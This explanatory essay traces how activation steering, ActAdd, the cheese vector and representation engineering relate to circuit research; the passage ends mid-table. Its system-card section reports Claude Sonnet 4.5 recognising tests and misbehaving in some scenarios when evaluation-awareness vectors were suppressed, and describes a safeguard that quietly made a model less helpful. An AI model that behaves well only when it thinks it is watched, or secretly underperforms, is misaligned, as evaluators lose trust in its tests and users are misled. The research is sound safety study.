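$$h'(x)=h(x)+a\,[h(x^+)-h(x^-)]$$

Now suppose that the current input is $x^-$ itself and that $a=1$:

$$h'(x^-)=h(x^-)+h(x^+)-h(x^-)=h(x^+)$$

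The original activation cancels out, so the model continues with the activation from the other run. This is activation patching if both activations come from the same layer and token as the one being changed.

For example, suppose the activation is (1, 4, 2) for the Louvre and (3, 1, 2) for the Colosseum. Subtracting the Colosseum's activation from the Louvre's gives (−2, 3, 0). Adding this difference to the Colosseum's activation gives (1, 4, 2), the same result as copying the activation from the Louvre run.

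The identity holds for any quantity, not just neural network activations, because replacing an old value with a new one is the same as adding the new value minus the old. Ablation fits the formula equally well, with zero in place of $h(x^+)$. The algebra alone is therefore weak evidence that the idea of steering came from patching.

### How steering goes further

Steering normally applies the vector to inputs that weren't used to compute it. Suppose a prompt about the Brandenburg Gate produces the activation (2, 2, 5). Adding (−2, 3, 0) gives (0, 5, 5), which matches none of the three original runs. The model may treat this as the Brandenburg Gate moved to Paris, but only if the difference between the Louvre and Colosseum activations has much the same effect when added to another landmark's activation. Steering needs this limited form of linearity, but patching doesn't because it copies the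 whole activation from a real run.

A larger coefficient also moves the activation beyond any value from the original runs. With $a=3$, the Colosseum's activation becomes (−3, 10, 2). Averaging differences over many pairs has a similar result, since the average need not match the difference for any one pair. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) formally treats interchange interventions as a special case of interventions that can set a variable to any value. Interchange interventions allow only values that arise in the model, so steering usually needs the wider class.

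Some methods fall between the two. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes distributed interchange interventions, which can swap a variable that the network spreads across many neurons. In the simplest case, the variable lies along one direction $d$ of length 1, and the experimenter swaps only that part of the activation:

$$h'(x)=h(x)+\left[d^{\top}h(x_s)-d^{\top}h(x)\right]d$$

Here $x_s$ is the input that supplies the new value. The change is a multiple of a fixed direction, as in steering, but its size depends on the run on $x_s$. Replacing $d^{\top}h(x_s)$ with zero gives RepE's projection step.

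Exact patching is of little use for control. If two prompts have the same number of tokens, copying the residual stream at every token in one layer from one prompt to the other gives the later layers exactly what they would have received from the first prompt, so a user could get the same output by typing that prompt. Copying only some of the activations typically gives an output between those of the two prompts, according to Heimersheim and Nanda.

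The contrast vector behind the 18.1-point gain on TruthfulQA comes from running the same input under truthful and untruthful instructions, so it resembles patching more closely than RepE's other vectors do. But asking the model to be truthful had not raised the standard score, so copying activations from the truthful run into the untruthful one probably would not have raised it either. The gain more likely came from the parts of the method that go beyond patching, such as adding the difference between the two runs' activations to an ordinary run, choosing its strength and changing several layers in turn.

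The aims usually differ too. Someone using patching to find a circuit learns from every swap that has no effect, while someone steering a model mainly wants a setting that works. The boundary between the research communities is less clear. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes how Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used patching to locate representations of truth in Llama 2, which they then studied with probes. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) used interchange interventions during training to give a network a chosen internal structure instead of looking for an existing one.

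### RepE's four kinds of evidence

Zou and colleagues recommend four kinds of experiment for judging whether a pattern of activity represents a concept, and each closely resembles an earlier method.

| RepE's term | What the researcher does | What it can show | Closest earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Predicts the concept from the activity, including on unfamiliar data | The activity accompanies the concept | Probing |
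| Manipulation | Strengthens or suppresses the activity | The activity affects behaviour | Activation editing |
| Termination | Removes the activity and measures the loss in performance | The activity is necessary | Ablation, or patching altered activations into a clean run |
| Recovery | Removes the concept completely, then reintroduces the activity | The activity is sufficient | Causal tracing, or patching clean activations into an altered run |

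Recovery and causal tracing both damage the model's processing and then test whether restoring one part repairs it. Causal tracing does the damage at the input, by adding noise to the subject, while recovery requires the researcher to remove the concept itself. Zou and colleagues left out recovery, the test closest to causal tracing, and ran only the other three kinds of experiment in their detailed comparison of methods for finding a direction for pleasant and unpleasant scenarios.

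Circuit research on patching can still help interpret the comparison. The direction based on "love" and "hate" steered the model well, but removing it caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. A direction can matter without being necessary if the model has another source of the same information, as it does when a backup head takes over. The experiment doesn't show whether that happened here, but patching other activations with the direction removed could help test it.

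### Common method or common descent?

Zou and colleagues cite research that used patching, including work by Meng and others on locating and editing facts, and Wang's circuit, which they mention as an example of what mechanistic interpretability had found. But for their own causal tests, they point to neuroscience and genetics. The evidence that ROME drew on Vig's work is an explicit credit, shared terminology and a shared author, and nothing comparable links RepE's tests to patching.

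A shared experimental method explains the similarity more easily. Researchers who can alter one part of a system tend to remove it to see whether it is necessary and restore it to see whether it is sufficient. Biologists did this long before anyone studied the internals of language models. Vig and colleagues arrived at patching through mediation analysis, and Zou and colleagues could have arrived at their tests through biology without drawing on circuit research.

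They may still have absorbed the idea from the patching papers they read. In that case, most of the credit for the basic method would go to the academic researchers who introduced it. Circuit researchers could claim a share for refining and popularizing patching, but there is no sign that RepE used their most distinctive additions, path patching and causal scrubbing. Patching could also have influenced RepE through activation addition, if Turner and the other developers of that method got their idea from patching.

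## Activation addition

Activation addition, or ActAdd, steers a language model by adding the difference between its activations on two short prompts. Alexander Turner and several collaborators developed the method in 2023, first on a small network that moves a mouse through mazes and then on GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Zou and colleagues acknowledge building on ActAdd, so if its developers took the idea from circuit research, RepE indirectly owes something to that field.

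### From "Hate" to "Love"

When Turner and colleagues gave GPT-2-XL the words "I hate you because", it continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". They took four steps to make the text more loving:

1. They ran the model on the word "Love" and saved the residual stream at each token, just before layer 6 of 48.
2. They did the same with "Hate".
3. They subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, token by token, and multiplied the result by 5. This number is the injection coefficient.
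4. They ran the model on "I hate you because", added the result to the stream just before layer 6, and let the model finish.

The model now continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The team chose this example from 30 samples and each later example in their first write-up from three, so typical results were somewhat less striking.

The table works through the addition with made-up numbers. In the real model, each entry is a vector of 1,600 numbers.

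| | Token 0 | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | start marker | I | hate | you | because |
| Activations on the prompt | 7 | 20 | 35 | 5 | 8 |
| Activations on "Love" | 7 | 4 | 1 | | |
| Activations on "Hate" | 7 | 1 | 3 | | |
| 5 × ("Love" − "Hate") | 0 | 15 | −10 | | |
| Steered activations | 7 | 35 | 25 | 5 | 8 |

GPT-2-XL splits "Hate" into two tokens, so the team added a space after "Love" to make the lengths match. A token can only take in information from the tokens before it, so the start marker has the same activation in every prompt and the subtraction cancels it out.

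The model predicts its next word from the activations at "because". The addition doesn't change those activations directly, so attention in the remaining layers has to carry its effect to that position. Adding a wedding vector at the end of a prompt instead of the beginning made the completions incoherent.

Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" gave rather unloving text, and the team recommended always using pairs. But in a blind comparison, a reader found plain "Love" more loving 15 times and "Love" minus "Hate" more loving 12 times, so the subtraction may matter less than the team thought. An hour's search for a vector that would make the model speak French failed. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but a lower-case version had little effect, though the two vectors were about the same length.

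The additions were also very large. At a coefficient of 1, the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector was about as long as the model's ordinary activations. The team used a coefficient of 10, so by their estimate about ten elevenths of the later layers' input came from the steering vector. Surprisingly, the model could still write sentences. To check whether any large disturbance would have the same effect, they added random vectors of matching length. At a coefficient of 1, a random vector changed the model's next-word probabilities more than the anger vector did, but it didn't visibly change the character of the text. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction as well as its length.

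### The wedding test

Ordinary prompting is a special case of activation addition, because adding the embeddings of some words to an empty residual stream before the first layer has the same effect as typing those words. The team therefore wanted to know whether a steering vector does more than add an extra word to the prompt.

They had GPT-4 write about recent trends in the wedding and shipping industries, split the text into sentences, and measured GPT-2-XL's perplexity on each sentence. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. They compared adding a vector for "weddings" minus a space before layer 16, with a coefficient of 1, to putting the token "weddings" in front of each sentence instead. The table gives the perplexity after each change divided by the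 perplexity before it.

| Change | Wedding sentences | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| Prepended token | 0.890 | 1.132 |

Starting the text with the token "weddings" and adding the steering vector helped the model predict wedding text by similar amounts. But the token made its predictions of unrelated text about 13% worse, while the vector had almost no effect on them, so the two interventions are clearly different. As the team pointed out, nobody would steer a conversation by typing a bare "weddings" at the start, so the result is weak evidence about whether steering is better than good prompting.

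The test also used gentler settings than many of the team's demonstrations. Adding the vector before layer 9 made the model noticeably worse at predicting the shipping sentences, while adding it between layers 10 and 17 did not. At layer 16, coefficients above 3 began to harm the model's general ability. The "Love" example used a coefficient of 5 at layer 6, and the team acknowledged that some of their demonstrations had probably harmed the model.

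Turner and colleagues later repeated the perplexity test on 300,000 web documents, half of them about weddings, and again found an improvement on wedding text with little change elsewhere. With the best choice of layer, over 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. The practical gains were smaller. On a standard set of prompts that tend to elicit abusive text, steering lowered the average toxicity score of OPT, an open model from Meta, from 0.134 to 0.112, but also made the model's writing less fluent. For the newer Llama 3, the score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108.

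### The cheese vector

The method came from an earlier experiment on a network with 3.5 million parameters. Lauro Langosco and others had trained the network to guide a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right part during training. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right.

Turner's first idea was to run the network on the same maze with and without the cheese, and subtract one set of activations from the other. He called the difference, a list of 32,768 numbers taken from about halfway through the network, the cheese vector. In 100 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, subtracting the vector reduced the median probability of the move towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03.

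At the mouse's starting square, this subtraction gives exactly the activations for the maze without cheese, so it is equivalent to activation patching. But the team computed the vector only at that square and kept subtracting it as the mouse moved to other squares, where the activations no longer cancel exactly.

Adding the vector had no effect, although it should have made the mouse keener if the vector measured how strongly the network was driven to reach cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another only when the cheese was in roughly the same place. The team's explanation was that subtracting the vector worked mostly by stopping the network from detecting cheese at that location, rather than by weakening its drive to reach cheese, which is what the vector's name suggests.

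The team also used the cheese vector to find parts of the network that track the cheese. The layer's activations form 128 grids, or channels, and Peli Grietzer looked through the ones that the vector affected. One of them, channel 55, had positive values wherever the cheese was. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) identifies 11 such channels. When the team replaced the activations in these channels with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of cases. It changed in 11% of cases when the replacement activations came from a maze with the cheese in the same place.

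Mini and colleagues could also draw the mouse to a chosen spot by setting a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, although this worked less well far from the usual route to the top right. Moving the real cheese was more effective than any edit, so the 11 channels can't be the network's only way of tracking it. They call what they found circuits. In this case a steering vector contributed to circuit research, whereas RepE's critics usually have in mind what circuit research contributed to RepE.

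### Who built on whom

People were adding difference vectors to neural networks well before the circuits tradition began in 2020. In 2015 Anders Larsen and others found that they could change an attribute of a generated image by adding a vector to the code the network generated it from. Tom White popularised the idea in 2016 with a "smile vector", the average code for smiling faces minus the average code for faces without a smile. Women in the dataset smiled more often than men, so White found that the vector also made faces less masculine unless both groups had the same balance of men and women. ActAdd's users face the same problem when they choose two prompts that should differ in only one respect.

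*Inference-Time Intervention* (Kenneth Li, Martin Wattenberg and others, 2023) describes the language-model method most similar to ActAdd. The method finds its truth direction from questions with labelled answers.

| Date | Work | Where the vector came from | Documented link to earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Larsen and others, image generator | Images with and without an attribute | |
| 2016 | White, image generators | Difference between two group averages | Larsen |
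| 2017 | Gabriel Goh, image and text models | Automatic search for meaningful directions | Sparse coding |
| May 2022 | Subramani and others, GPT-2 small | Optimisation, separately for each sentence | Word-vector arithmetic, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe |
| January 2023 | Cheese vector | One maze with and without cheese | Research on a "truth vector" |
| May 2023 | ActAdd, GPT-2-XL | Two contrasting prompts | The cheese vector; also cites all the work above |
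| June 2023 | *Inference-Time Intervention* | Labelled true and false answers | Burns and others on truth directions |
| October 2023 | RepE | Many contrasting prompts, or two prompts for each input | ActAdd and others |
| December 2023 | Contrastive activation addition, Llama 2 | Average over many prompt pairs | ActAdd; Turner was a co-author |

The January date for the cheese vector comes from Turner's later recollection. It fits the team's first account of the maze experiments, published in March 2023, which contains forecasts that he had made earlier and revised on 4 March. The team published ActAdd's GPT-2-XL results online in May and as a preprint in August.

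The closest precedents for ActAdd may not have inspired it. Turner's team cited the image work in May 2023, but nothing indicates that the cheese vector came from it. On 9 March Turner raised one of his forecasts, partly because he had been learning about related work. This suggests that he had the idea before he knew much of the literature. The team said they preferred a quick experiment to a literature review.

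They named one inspiration, research on a "truth vector". This was most likely the December 2022 paper by Collin Burns and others, which Mini and colleagues include in their references. *Inference-Time Intervention* cites the same paper among the work that suggested its approach. Turner and colleagues describe Li's method as an independent development, and a shared source would help explain why two groups arrived at similar methods within a few months. Burns and others were trying to extract knowledge from a model without labelled examples, which did not require them to trace any circuits.

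Subramani's group showed in 2022 that adding a vector could make GPT-2 small produce a chosen sentence. They started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until the model wrote that sentence. They could then change the sentiment of a text by adding and subtracting such vectors. Turner and colleagues took the term "steering vector" from this work, but they got a usable vector from just two runs of the model, without optimisation, so they could try out an idea in minutes.

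The link from ActAdd to RepE is better documented than most of the others. Zou and colleagues cite ActAdd and tested a variant of it. Dan Hendrycks, the RepE paper's last author, had commented on the GPT-2-XL results in May 2023, five months before that paper came out. Both methods rely on contrasting pairs of inputs, but Zou's group could have taken this feature from either ActAdd or Burns and others, who had given a model the same question with each of two opposite answers.

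Adding a vector has since become the standard way to steer a model. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, calls it "the typical approach" before discussing concepts that don't lie along a straight line.

### What circuit research contributed

The team used TransformerLens, Neel Nanda's library from the circuits community, to save activations in all their GPT-2-XL experiments. But they were already considering dropping it because it used too much memory, and any software that can read and overwrite activations would have worked. They had already used the basic method on the maze network, which isn't a transformer, with code they wrote themselves.

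Circuit research gave Turner and colleagues some of their concepts and helped them understand a vector they already knew how to make. They describe their method in terms of the residual stream, citing Elhage's 2021 paper, and use that paper's point that the stream is a sum. This implies that the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at layer 20 still contains the difference between the two words' embeddings, plus whatever the first 20 layers have added. When the team added only the embedding difference at layer 20, the text barely became angrier, so most of the effect came from what the layers had computed.

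A less obvious link is *Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 *Distill* article by Jacob Hilton, Chris Olah, Gabriel Goh and others. It shows that editing the network of an agent that plays a simple video game can make the agent blind to particular objects. Turner's team later called this result conceptually similar to their own. Early in the maze project, Turner gave a 70% chance that his method would do at least as well as one of the article's edits, so he knew of the circuit researchers' intervention at about the time he was developing his own. But by his account he wrote down these forecasts just after the first success with the cheese vector, so they don't show that the article gave him the idea.

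The personal connections are real but hard to interpret:

- **Neel Nanda** gave feedback on the original proposal for the maze project, before the cheese vector existed. There is no record of what he suggested, and Mini and colleagues credit the vector to Turner.
- **Chris Olah** is thanked, along with Nanda, in the GPT-2-XL write-up. By then the team already had the method.
- **Gabriel Goh** looked for meaningful directions in 2017 and co-wrote *Zoom In* three years later. If this carried an idea from one field to the other, it went from vector editing to circuits.
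- **Martin Wattenberg** worked in both fields, but his work on concept activation vectors came four years before *Toy Models of Superposition*, so he didn't need the circuits tradition to introduce him to directions.

The best evidence that activation addition owes something to circuit research is how the team described the maze project. *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network*, their online series about it, is subtitled "Mechanistic interpretability on a pretrained policy network", and Turner later called the cheese vector his first idea for interpreting the network. If all such projects count as circuit research, ActAdd can be claimed as one of its results, but the label doesn't show that the idea depended on earlier circuit work. To make the vector, Turner only had to run the network twice and subtract one set of activations from the other, without reading any weights or working out how the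 parts of the network were connected.

Turner's stated motive was shard theory, which holds that training gives an agent a collection of goals, or "shards", rather than one fixed objective, and that each shard becomes active in situations like those in which it was rewarded during training. If the active goal depends on the situation, the network should represent it in its activations, where an experimenter can change it without retraining. Turner wrote that he would not have tried the project or its interventions without shard theory, but that he had not yet carefully worked out how much credit the theory deserved.

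The team also argued that nobody needs mechanistic interpretability to understand what the "Love" vector does, because it comes from ordinary words. This is a little optimistic, given that the cheese vector did not do what its name suggests. But they found this out by adding the vector and trying it in other mazes, without needing to trace a circuit.

### The argument over task vectors

The GPT-2-XL results got an enthusiastic response online in May 2023, and one reader called them the most impressive concrete achievement in AI alignment so far. Hendrycks, however, asked the team for a more thorough discussion of related work. He had looked for a comparison with *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, a December 2022 paper, and eventually found one sentence about it in a footnote.

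"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" introduced task vectors, which are differences between weights instead of activations. A researcher fine-tunes a model on a task, subtracts the old weights from the new ones, and adds the result to a model's weights to strengthen the behaviour or subtracts it to weaken it. Hendrycks said he didn't know whether the difference between task vectors and activation addition mattered. If it didn't, he argued, readers were celebrating an idea already published by academics outside their community, which would reflect badly on their ability to recognise progress elsewhere.

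Part of the dispute came from an odd break in the formatting, which had led Hendrycks to think that the discussion of related work covered only two papers, when it covered more than ten. Turner moved the footnoted material into the main discussion and added a paragraph on task vectors. He replied that task vectors were very different from ActAdd because they require fine-tuning and change the weights, while ActAdd leaves the weights unchanged. Another reader pointed out that ActAdd also takes far less compute, since it needs only a few runs of the model and hardly any data.

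Hendrycks agreed that the efficiency was worth noting, but asked whether it reduced performance. Arguments about how the methods work couldn't answer that question, and another participant agreed that the team should compare the two methods directly, for example on reducing toxic text. Turner and colleagues' later paper includes a table that separates methods that change weights from methods that change activations, but they left fine-tuning out of their toxicity tests, explaining that they were interested in lighter interventions.

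A second critic thought Hendrycks had focused too much on one paper. This critic considered activation vectors in image models the closest precedent, followed by work on controlling generated text and on patching or probing language models. The critic said Turner's team had "adapted some well-explored ideas" to a new use, and that calling activation additions a new way of interacting with language models could mislead readers. Turner thanked the critic and expected the comments to improve the paper.

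The critics mainly complained that the team had given academic machine learning too little credit. Patching came up as a precedent, but only as one item in a longer list. When the RepE paper appeared later that year, Yonatan Belinkov made a similar complaint about it, and this time Hendrycks was one of the authors.

### Turner's claim to priority

A year later, Turner thought his work was getting too little credit. After Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude in May 2024, he wrote that he had been "extremely prescient" about activation engineering, his team's name for steering models by changing their activations. He asked researchers to cite the maze and GPT-2-XL papers more often. He also described RepE as later work in a field that grew out of his research and Li's concurrent work.

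Turner was wrong to write that he had made his prediction well before anyone tried steering vectors on language models, because Subramani and others had done so in May 2022. His own team had acknowledged in 2023 that they were not the first to steer a language model by adding vectors to its activations. They claimed only to be the first to do it without using optimisation to find the vectors. That claim is consistent with the earlier work they cite, including Nanda's edits to Othello-GPT, which used directions from trained probes.

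Turner's forecasts were good but less steady than he later suggested. After the cheese vector worked in a few mazes, he gave a 60% chance that the same approach could quickly change a language model's values without further training. On 4 March 2023 he lowered this to 35%, after several other vectors failed in the maze, and five days later he raised it to 65%. In 2024 he wrote that he had "stood by" the hypothesis, without mentioning the drop.

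His account of RepE's origins is only partly right. Zou's group also built on older research. Their method for reading concepts has no counterpart in ActAdd, which changes a model's activations but doesn't measure how strongly a concept is present.

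## Which results belong to which tradition

Scoring circuit research and RepE separately requires deciding which results count for which field. Even under the obvious rule, which credits circuit research with all of mechanistic interpretability, several of the best-known steering results could count for either field, depending on how "mechanistic interpretability" is defined.

### How "mechanistic" got four meanings

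Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps. The term has since acquired four meanings, two of which Saphra and Wiegreffe call technical and two cultural.

The narrow technical meaning requires a causal mechanism, which is a function that turns some variables (the causes) into others (the effects). Research qualifies if it finds such functions between a network's input and its output. For example, when a model reads "ABABA", attention heads called induction heads find an earlier "A" and the letter that followed it, so the model predicts "B". Studies that only compare prompts with answers, or only describe how activations are arranged, don't qualify.

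Some researchers want a stricter test that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Most early circuit research would fail it, including the induction-head account, which leaves out how the model recognises that the text repeats.

In its broad technical sense, "mechanistic" describes any study of a model's internals. Circuit researchers encouraged this usage by defining their work as reverse engineering, which requires looking inside the model. People then began to call any work that looks inside a model "mechanistic". Researchers now use gradients, the basis of many saliency maps, to find circuits, so the field has readmitted some of what Olah wanted to exclude.

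In its narrow cultural meaning, the term refers to the work of a particular community. Many of its members joined from outside language processing, and some from outside machine learning, because they believed that AI might threaten human survival and that understanding models could reduce the danger. In his 2022 guide, Neel Nanda gave no strict technical definition and wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste.

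In its broad cultural meaning, "mechanistic interpretability" includes all interpretability research. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that academics adopted the label as the community grew partly because students wanted to work on it and charities had given millions of dollars in grants for it. Jacob Andreas, an academic who studies language models, wrote in 2024 that "mechanistic" seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

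Since both broad meanings include RepE, anyone keeping score has to use a narrow meaning or a different rule.

### Sorting by unit or by aim

One alternative is to sort results by their unit of analysis, assigning those about connected components to circuit research and those about patterns of activity across a layer to RepE. Zou and colleagues draw the contrast this way. But circuit researchers study such patterns too, so this rule would assign a study of one feature to RepE even if its authors meant it as the first step towards a circuit.

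Some methods use the same unit to trace circuits and to steer the model. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses directions associated with possible answers to trace the circuit that produces an answer, then tests whether steering along those directions redirects the model's output.

The other option is to sort results by aim, crediting explanation to circuit research and control to RepE. Nanda's guide made a similar distinction when it separated the ROME paper's patching from its editing. But the aims overlap, because researchers often change a model's behaviour to test an explanation, and RepE's developers also offer explanations, such as their claim that models have an internal concept of truth.

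Sorting results by aim would also settle the dispute before anyone looked at the evidence. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that circuit research has produced little of practical use. If every successful attempt to control a model counts as RepE, circuit researchers can't be credited with many practical successes, whatever they achieve.

### Where recent surveys draw the line

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) uses a technical definition of mechanistic research that includes RepE. Research qualifies if it investigates how a network solves a general class of problems, rather than why it made one particular decision. The review's examples include circuits, probes and representation subspaces, and it cites Zou and colleagues for the last. Its contributors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, so this broad definition isn't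 the view of one laboratory.

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches within the field. In reverse engineering, researchers start with the parts of a network and try to work out what each one does, while in concept-based interpretability they start with a concept and look for the parts that represent it. RepE takes the concept-based approach, since its users choose a concept such as honesty before they collect any activations. This distinction may describe the difference between the traditions better than the contrast between circuits and representations does, but it turns their dispute into one between two branches of the same field.

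Sharkey and colleagues also make it harder to separate explanation from control. They define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals, including better control. Steering with a vector found by trial and error might still not count as understanding, because the user may know nothing about the mechanism.

Bartoszcze and colleagues, who support RepE, treat mechanistic interpretability, prompt engineering and fine-tuning as alternatives to it. They distinguish RepE from mechanistic interpretability because RepE doesn't try to break the network into individual units. They are less consistent about probing, which they first list among the approaches that differ from RepE and later include among its methods for reading representations.

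*Unboxing the Black Box* defines mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's inner computations into "human-understandable algorithms". A steering vector on its own is not an algorithm, so a strict reading of this definition would exclude it. But the survey also describes the boundary as blurred and mechanistic methods as "top-down", the same label Zou and colleagues use to set RepE apart from circuit research.

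*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives steering vectors their own section and presents them as one of the most direct ways to test whether a feature affects a model's output or is only correlated with it.

Steering would therefore count as a RepE result under the RepE survey and as a mechanistic interpretability result under the 2026 survey.

### Steering by circuit researchers

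Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic steered with a single autoencoder feature, is the best-known hybrid. In the research behind it, Anthropic's researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They could probably have made a similar vector by contrasting prompts, as Turner's team did for weddings, but an autoencoder can also find features nobody thought to look for.

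Saphra and Wiegreffe count the 2024 paper on the refusal direction, by Andy Arditi, Nanda and others, as research by the mechanistic interpretability community. But the paper studies a single direction that largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request, and a direction is also RepE's unit of analysis.

Arditi also co-wrote *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic's research programme. To get a vector for a character trait such as sycophancy, the team took a model's average activations when it showed the trait and subtracted its average activations when it didn't. They used the vectors to monitor and control the model's character, which Zou and colleagues call reading and control. When fine-tuning changed a model's character, the shift along a persona vector correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model showed the trait. Little about the study apart from its authorship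 would place it with circuit research.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used steering for a different purpose, to test whether models can report on their own internal states. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, asked Claude models to talk about a word such as "dust", recorded their activations, and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added the resulting vector to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an "injected thought". A trial counted as a success only if the model said it did before mentioning the word, and then identified the word correctly.

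Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect one. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied noticing anything and added that "the ocean remains calm". To check whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey also added them during unrelated questions to which the model normally answered no. The model didn't say yes more often.

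Sorting by aim doesn't work for this experiment because Lindsey was not trying to control the model, trace the computation, or identify the mechanism.

By contrast, Anthropic's 2025 work on circuit tracing used interventions to check an explanation. The researchers replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate the computation of an MLP layer, and drew graphs of how features influenced one another. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This intervention is both patching and steering, but its purpose was to test whether the model identified the state first and then its capital. The researchers found that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter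 of the prompts they tried.

### Steering in system cards

AI companies publish system cards to describe their tests of a new model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports one of the most consequential uses of steering, which combined vectors from both traditions.

The researchers were worried that the model behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests. In 100 artificial scenarios that gave it a chance to misbehave, the model never did, and more than 80% of the time it said it suspected a test. So the researchers suppressed, one at a time, 14 vectors that seemed related to recognising a test. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

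Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten random autoencoder features of the same size caused no misconduct, so the misbehavior wasn't just a result of disturbing the model. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without any steering. In another set of tests, on financial crimes, suppressing the vectors caused no misconduct.

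One result cannot be divided fairly between the two traditions. In longer automated audits, two vectors stood out for increasing several kinds of worrying behaviour. One was an autoencoder feature, and the other came from a pair of prompts. The researchers had also chosen some of the autoencoder features because they pointed in similar directions to the prompt-based vectors, so they had used a RepE-style method to help select features from a circuits tool.

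Even people who follow the field can credit such results to the wrong group. The forum post *Balancing Rigor and Utility* discusses a decision by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind to rely less on reverse engineering. It supports the decision with "the team's results" and then describes the rise from 0% to 8% in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic ran that experiment.

Later system cards also draw on both traditions. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic lists attribution graphs and autoencoder features among its practical tools for assessing alignment. Anthropic again suppressed representations related to recognising tests. Some kinds of misconduct rose modestly, chiefly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, according to the result quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic said that suspecting a test may simply be part of how the model recognises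 misuse, in which case the suspicion would also protect real users. Thezvi points out that this shouldn't be very hard to check.

Autoencoder features can also be used in place of RepE's reading vectors. According to *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, an automated system checked samples of the model's training transcripts for features related to concepts such as deception and distress.

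By June 2026 steering had also become part of a product. *Behold Mythos!* (2026) describes the original safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which made the model less effective when users asked for help building highly capable AI. The model's card named steering vectors as one possible method, along with changes to the prompt and light fine-tuning. Anthropic didn't tell users when this happened, and has since modified the policy. The safeguards were meant to change the model's behavior rather than explain it, so sorting by aim would credit this use of steering to RepE, even though Anthropic is the main home of circuit research.

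The table applies the rules to these results. Under the narrow technical meaning, a result belongs to circuit research if it traces at least some of the steps between an internal cause and the output, and to RepE otherwise.

| Result | Causal steps | Community | Unit | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Claude | RepE | Circuits | RepE | Both |
| Refusal direction | RepE | Circuits | RepE | Both |
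| Persona vectors | RepE | Circuits | RepE | RepE |
| Concept injection | RepE | Circuits | RepE | Neither |
| Sonnet 4.5 steering tests | RepE | Circuits | RepE | Neither |
| Circuit tracing | Circuits | Circuits | Circuits | Circuits |
| Circuits behind refusal steering | Circuits | Academic | Both | Circuits |

The first five results belong to circuit research if we classify them by their authors' community, and to RepE if we classify them by their unit of analysis, so a supporter of either side could claim all five without misreporting any experiment.

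The last row refers to the study by Cheng and colleagues at the University of Maryland, who used circuit methods to explain steering. One of them, Sarah Wiegreffe, co-wrote *Mechanistic?* and comes from academic language research. If we assigned results by community, this study would therefore not count as circuit research, even though it is one of the clearest uses of circuit methods.

### The circuits through which steering acts

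Cheng and colleagues compared runs of the same model with and without a refusal vector. They treated the model as a graph whose connections link attention layers, MLP layers and the output, estimated how much of the vector's effect passed through each connection, and kept the most important ones. They measured whether a circuit $C$ was good enough with a score called faithfulness:

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

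Here $m$ is the logit of the next word that the steered model prefers minus the logit of the one that the unsteered model prefers. $M$ is the whole steered model and $\varnothing$ is the unsteered one. To find $m(C)$, the researchers let steering act only through the connections in the circuit $C$. If $m$ is −4 without steering, 6 with it and 4.5 with only the circuit steered, the circuit accounts for (4.5 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 85% of the effect.

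Reaching 85% took between 8% and 11% of the connections in three small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10%. Three ways of making the vector produced quite different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90% and were largely interchangeable. This helps explain why many different directions can steer the same behaviour, since the later layers can process them in much the same way.

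An attention head selects which earlier tokens to read from and determines what information to copy from them. To find out which of these functions matters for steering, Cheng and colleagues blocked the steering vector's influence on one part of the model at a time.

| What they blocked | Average loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
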